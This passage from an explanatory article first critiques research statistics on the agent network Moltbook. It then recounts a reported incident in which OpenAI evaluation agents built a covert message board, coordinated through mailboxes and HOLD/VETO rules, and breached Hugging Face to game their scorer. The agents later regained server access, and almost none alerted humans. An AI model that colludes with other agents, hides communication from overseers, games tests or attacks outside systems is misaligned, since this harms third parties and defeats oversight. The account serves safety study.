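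Departures alone wouldn't reduce the overlap this far. If 24 percent of a community's members returned to it the next day and newcomers replaced the rest, J would be about 0.14. If the returning agents instead landed at random in one of 56 equally large communities, the number *Let There Be Claws* found in its comment network, J would be about 0.002, close to the reported value. In that case, knowing an agent's community on one day would barely help predict its community on the next.

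Part of this reshuffling may come from the method. A clustering algorithm run on each day's links can move an agent to a different cluster because of one or two comments. Researchers must also match each community with its successor, because comparing it with every community on the next day lowers the average J. If 56 communities of equal size never changed, comparing each with all 56 would still give an average J of only 0.018.

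Agents' links to submolts would probably look much more stable than their links to each other. Feng and colleagues found that 86 percent of agents took part in only one submolt, although many of these agents were barely active, and about 70 percent of posts appeared in "general". A returning agent would therefore often go back to the same submolt, even if it met different agents there.

Lu, Meng and colleagues report a Jaccard overlap of 0.117 between the participants of different discussion threads, not between successive days in one community. The corresponding figure was 0.269 at a conference where people met face to face.

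### Activity in bursts

The same poster gives Moltbook a burstiness of 0.789. The usual formula is

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between actions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 if all gaps are equal, 0 if actions occur at random at a constant average rate, and close to 1 if short bursts alternate with long silences. A value of 0.789 means that the standard deviation is about 8.5 times the average gap.

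Agents can produce bursts without reacting to one another. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes, writes ten comments one second apart and stops has a B of about 0.5, even though its timer is perfectly regular.

Pooling different agents can also create apparent bursts. If half of the gaps come from agents that act at random about once a second, and half from agents that act at random about once every 100 seconds, B is 0 for each agent but 0.26 for the pooled gaps. *Form Without Function* pooled 545,833 gaps from the 100 most active persistent agents. These gaps failed its test for random timing, but because they were pooled, that result is weak evidence of bursts by itself. Stronger evidence is that 26 percent of the gaps were shorter than a second, which suggests scripts that send many messages at once.

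### Does feedback change what agents do?

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive batches (of ten, for example) and used software to compare the posts' meanings. If agents responded to votes, each batch should shift in meaning toward the previous batch's most popular posts and away from its least popular ones. On average, the posts did not shift this way, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

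They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones were, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day. This is good evidence against large, lasting changes of subject. It is weaker evidence against the spread of errors, because an agent could adopt one false claim without noticeably changing the average meaning of 20 posts. The test also leaves out most agents, because they posted too little.

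Changes in the meanings of words don't seem to build on one another either. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.167 between successive changes on Moltbook, no higher than when their order was shuffled. On Reddit and PTT, two forums used by people, the correlations were 0.313 and 0.622, both higher than when the order was shuffled.

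Feng and colleagues conclude instead that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma (Moltbook's popularity score) and fell to about 35 percent for agents with a karma of 5.

Much of that pattern could arise even if agents did not respond to votes. If an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share of its posts that come after it is (n − 1)/(2n). This share is 33 percent for an agent with three posts, 45 percent for one with ten and almost 50 percent for one with hundreds. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed this level, and they would do so even without responding to votes if early posts tended to collect more votes.

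Feng and colleagues also found that 71 percent of 9,214 agents strayed further from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. The study had no comparison group, and agents in its dataset strayed from their personas during their first week regardless of votes. Also, 57 percent of all posts in the dataset were formulaic commands for trading a token, including 356,389 on February 9. An agent that posted these commands would seem to abandon its persona whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

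The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An agent could post more after a popular post, and stray from its persona, without moving toward what other agents liked. The test with shuffled votes is better controlled, but neither study assigned votes at random. Researchers have assigned votes at random on a platform for people, where one added upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

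Agents seem to respond to the posts they are reading. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 percent of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent on other posts. Some topics may provoke hostility in both posts and comments. If the posts do influence the comments, it would not be surprising if the effect were short-lived, since a thread enters an agent's context and may be gone from it by the agent's next visit. Whether an agent remembers anything from earlier visits depends on its owner's setup.

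### If the agents did influence one another

Moltbook's structure would favor errors that spread widely but die out quickly. If a hub has two-way links to 1,000 agents, the network's largest eigenvalue ρ(A) is about 32, so even a weakly contagious error could persist around the hub. If the 1,000 agents only read the hub's posts, ρ(A) is 0. The hub can still mislead all of them once, but the error can return to it only by another route. When agents leave, their errors leave with them, but newcomers can still read their posts.

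Conventions would probably spread across the whole platform instead of surviving in local groups, because agents rarely keep the same partners. But most agents leave too soon to take part. In the naming game, groups of 24 agents needed up to 15 rounds to agree, while only 7 percent of Moltbook accounts acted more than 20 times in the first twelve days. The few very active agents could therefore have a large effect. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) examines how much the network depends on such a core.

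Turnover alone would not keep the agents' views apart. *Form Without Function* records about 121,000 agents and 8 million posts and comments, so roughly 1.5 percent of events brought in a newcomer. At that rate, in Hendrickx and Martin's averaging model, only about 1.5 percent of the variance in newcomers' views would remain. Yet Li, Li and Zhou found that posts stayed very different from one another and did not become more alike. This fits other evidence that the agents influence one another only weakly. However, the model assumes that all agents are equally active, and agents may write about different subjects without disagreeing.

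Lu, Meng and colleagues argue instead that the network keeps norms from spreading on Moltbook, because its discussions consist of a hub and spectators who don't interact with one another. They didn't test this in their simulations, since none of the four simulated networks had a hub. When 5 percent of the simulated agents started with a norm, it reached 91 percent of agents that met in pairs but under 2 percent of those that met in groups of three and followed the majority. In a separate experiment with 22 language models, adoption under identical conditions ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model.

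Widespread phrases don't prove that agents influence each other either. Holtz found that 34 percent of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16 percent of messages. Near-duplicates were rare, so agents apparently weren't rewording what they had read. A few owners running scripts could produce this pattern.

Moltbook provides little evidence about how agents with a common task would behave, because an agent there loses nothing by ignoring a false post or another agent's convention. A programming agent that needs another agent's module to finish its own has to act on what it receives. The same is true of agents that jointly pursue a goal nobody assigned them.

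## How did isolated agents build a network and misbehave together?

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents was taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Unlike most agents on Moltbook, they had a shared problem and a reason to act on one another's messages. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but they found a place to leave messages, organized themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The links between agents formed and changed while they worked, so the incident is direct evidence about a changing network, although it has no comparison group.

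*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. It was written by two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

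### From no links to one shared store

OpenAI's design included no communication links between the agents. From July 7, the company launched tens of thousands of them, each with its own task and closed environment. But they all installed software from the same internal server, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On July 8, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas on the server.

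| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8, late evening | One agent posts a request for help |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| July 9, morning | The first agent hands its findings to a successor |
| July 11, morning | Hundreds of agents turn to attacking Hugging Face |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
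| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board. This count isn't enough to calculate a reproduction number, because many agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, and agents usually found the board on their own while exploring the server.

Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it attracted far fewer messages. OpenAI estimated that the later board carried at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the server in this period.

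A store that 1,200 agents can read and write allows more than 1.4 million one-way links, but only if every agent reads entries by all the others. By the evening of July 9, the list of messages had reached 14 megabytes, and some agents looked for ways to avoid reading it all. One created a personal mailbox, which stayed empty. Five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time other agents adopted it. One agent copied the idea from a mailbox that was only seven minutes old.

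More than a third of the messages were replies to a particular agent or addressed one by name. Agents with identical tasks sought one another out and formed teams, a kind of partner choice that can make collusion easier. Within three days, the agents had therefore created many narrower channels on a board that anyone could read.

### Coordinators, assignments and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the successor began to direct other agents.

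Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9, but only about 5 percent by July 11, when it was less active and other coordinators had emerged. The estimates are rough because the total and the successor's share are based on different ways of recognizing an assignment.

It also influenced agents it didn't address, because those it did address often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17 to 48 percent.

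However, few of the messages were orders. Of the messages that the researchers could classify, about half shared information or ideas, more than a quarter asked questions or made requests, and only about 5 percent were in the category that includes assignments and holds.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could own a resource, use HOLD to tell others to leave it alone, and use VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

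Nothing enforced these rules, and they sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Anyone could post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity on July 13, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

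The rules occasionally restrained the group. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the idea had played a leading part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How most of the board joined one attack

The agents with impossible tasks wanted a general way to make the automated scorer accept their work. They hoped private data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it and posted it on the board.

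The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly. In total, about 700 agents joined, or 58 percent of those that used the board between July 8 and 13. These percentages don't describe agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board.

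News of a breakthrough apparently did more than a coordinator's orders to get agents to join. Wijk and colleagues used software to label the reasons that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour of recruitment. Each agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

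Much of this work rested on the agents' belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI hadn't included such a check. PHASEONE10841 passed this belief to its successor along with its useful findings, and the successor organized much of the board's work around the belief. The belief was reasonable, since the published version of ExploitGym does include such a check, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

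The board also spread corrections. When agents made overconfident predictions about when their environments would next reset, others could see whether a reset had happened and soon reported that the predictions were wrong. But agents normally stopped running once they submitted their work, so they couldn't report how the scorer had treated it. The error about the scorer was therefore the hardest to check, and it guided hundreds of agents for days.

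### What survives when the agents stop

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know why.

Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the hubs, so this isn't clear evidence that removing hubs disables a network. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. On July 13, they turned back to OpenAI's own server, and at least one new coordinator emerged, which shows that the group could still organize after losing many members.

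A shared store helps explain why. Suppose ten agents know a useful fact, and each has a 10 percent chance of stopping in any hour. After two days, there is a 94 percent chance that all ten have stopped. If they have, the fact is lost unless they told other agents or wrote it in the store. A stored fact remains available until someone deletes it, even while no agent is running.

In the averaging model, an entry in a store acts like an agent that never changes its view and never leaves. Hendrickx and Martin showed that turnover prevents consensus, assuming that newcomers arrive with views of their own. On the board, newcomers could read earlier agents' entries before forming a view, so turnover could leave the group's shared beliefs largely unchanged. This is an inference, since nobody measured how those beliefs changed as agents came and went.

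Some agents also kept backup notes for themselves on the board, because their environments sometimes reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages in place. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

The store remained useful to later agents after most of the original ones had gone. One later group rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it on July 19 to regain administrator access to the server.

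#### Why deleting the messages wasn't enough

Deleting a message board that agents have built doesn't necessarily stop new agents from building another. OpenAI dates the first message between its agents to May 12, during training. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but they decided not to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, which deleted all the messages. New agents had built another board by July 8.

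Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) presents the July shutdown as a failed attempt to stop the messaging. But OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the board or understand its importance, and that the repairs focused on the security flaw.

The new agents couldn't have learned from the deleted messages. But most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier boards existed. In some training runs, agents benefited from using improvised channels, which reinforced the behavior. A tendency to look for other agents may therefore have remained in the model's weights, though PHASEONE10841 could also have worked out the idea from what it saw on the server.

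After July 19, OpenAI disabled 311 parts of the server that agents had used for messages, then removed the server from this research environment. By July 25, OpenAI had also stopped training and running the model.

### Why so many agents went along

Impossible tasks are the best-supported explanation for why agents sought help. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with unsolved tasks kept working longer, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. Impossible tasks also don't explain why an agent would help others cheat instead of cheating alone.

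The agents' shared model could explain that. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If 533 copies of a model read the same news and each independently has a 90 percent chance of joining an attack, about 480 will join without imitating one another. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behavior wasn't unique to one model, but OpenAI trained both. The problem also wasn't confined to ExploitGym. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a public German wiki by what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents.

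Some agents clearly acted to help their peers. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

But many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they saw little to lose by helping. Others gave in to pressure. The successor assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, especially among agents whose budgets had nearly run out. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. It is therefore hard to tell whether volunteers acted out of generosity, obedience, or a belief that they had nothing to lose.

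The board made cooperation on this scale possible. Individual OpenAI agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, so agents could misbehave without a group. But the board let hundreds of agents use one agent's discovery within hours, and it gave agents with different tasks a common project. It may also have made the attack seem more acceptable. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

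That agent gave two of these explanations, and researchers can't use the incident to separate them. The transcripts don't show whether agents needed to see a certain number of others join first, as in threshold models of cascades, or would have joined anyway after reading about the breakthrough. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model with solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a board, and sometimes hide how many other agents had joined. They would then need to repeat the test with other models.

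After the incident, OpenAI also tested agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use. In preliminary tests, this setup made agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure, so their behavior probably depended heavily on their setup. However, the tests did not measure whether agents joined others in attacking infrastructure.

The agents shared information with each other, but none reported the problem to a human. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Yet in all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead, where the readers were mostly other participants.

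### How far to trust the account

The basic counts are more reliable than the explanations. The researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection of transcripts, which covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The set they had used earlier in August contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

But most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they can't show how those agents differed from the many that never did. About 7 percent contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, though they may have missed subtler ones.

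The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The investigators warn that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

The investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13 and had to answer seven agreed questions. It left out how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers couldn't run the main model, though doing so might have helped them tell the explanations apart.

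Readers on LessWrong objected to these restrictions, and one argued that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation can remove material from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text, and that they accepted no payment apart from free use of its models. But they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

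OpenAI's own report fills some of the gaps, especially about training, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes the report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. Platformer points out that OpenAI wasn't required to publish so much detail or to give the outside researchers access.
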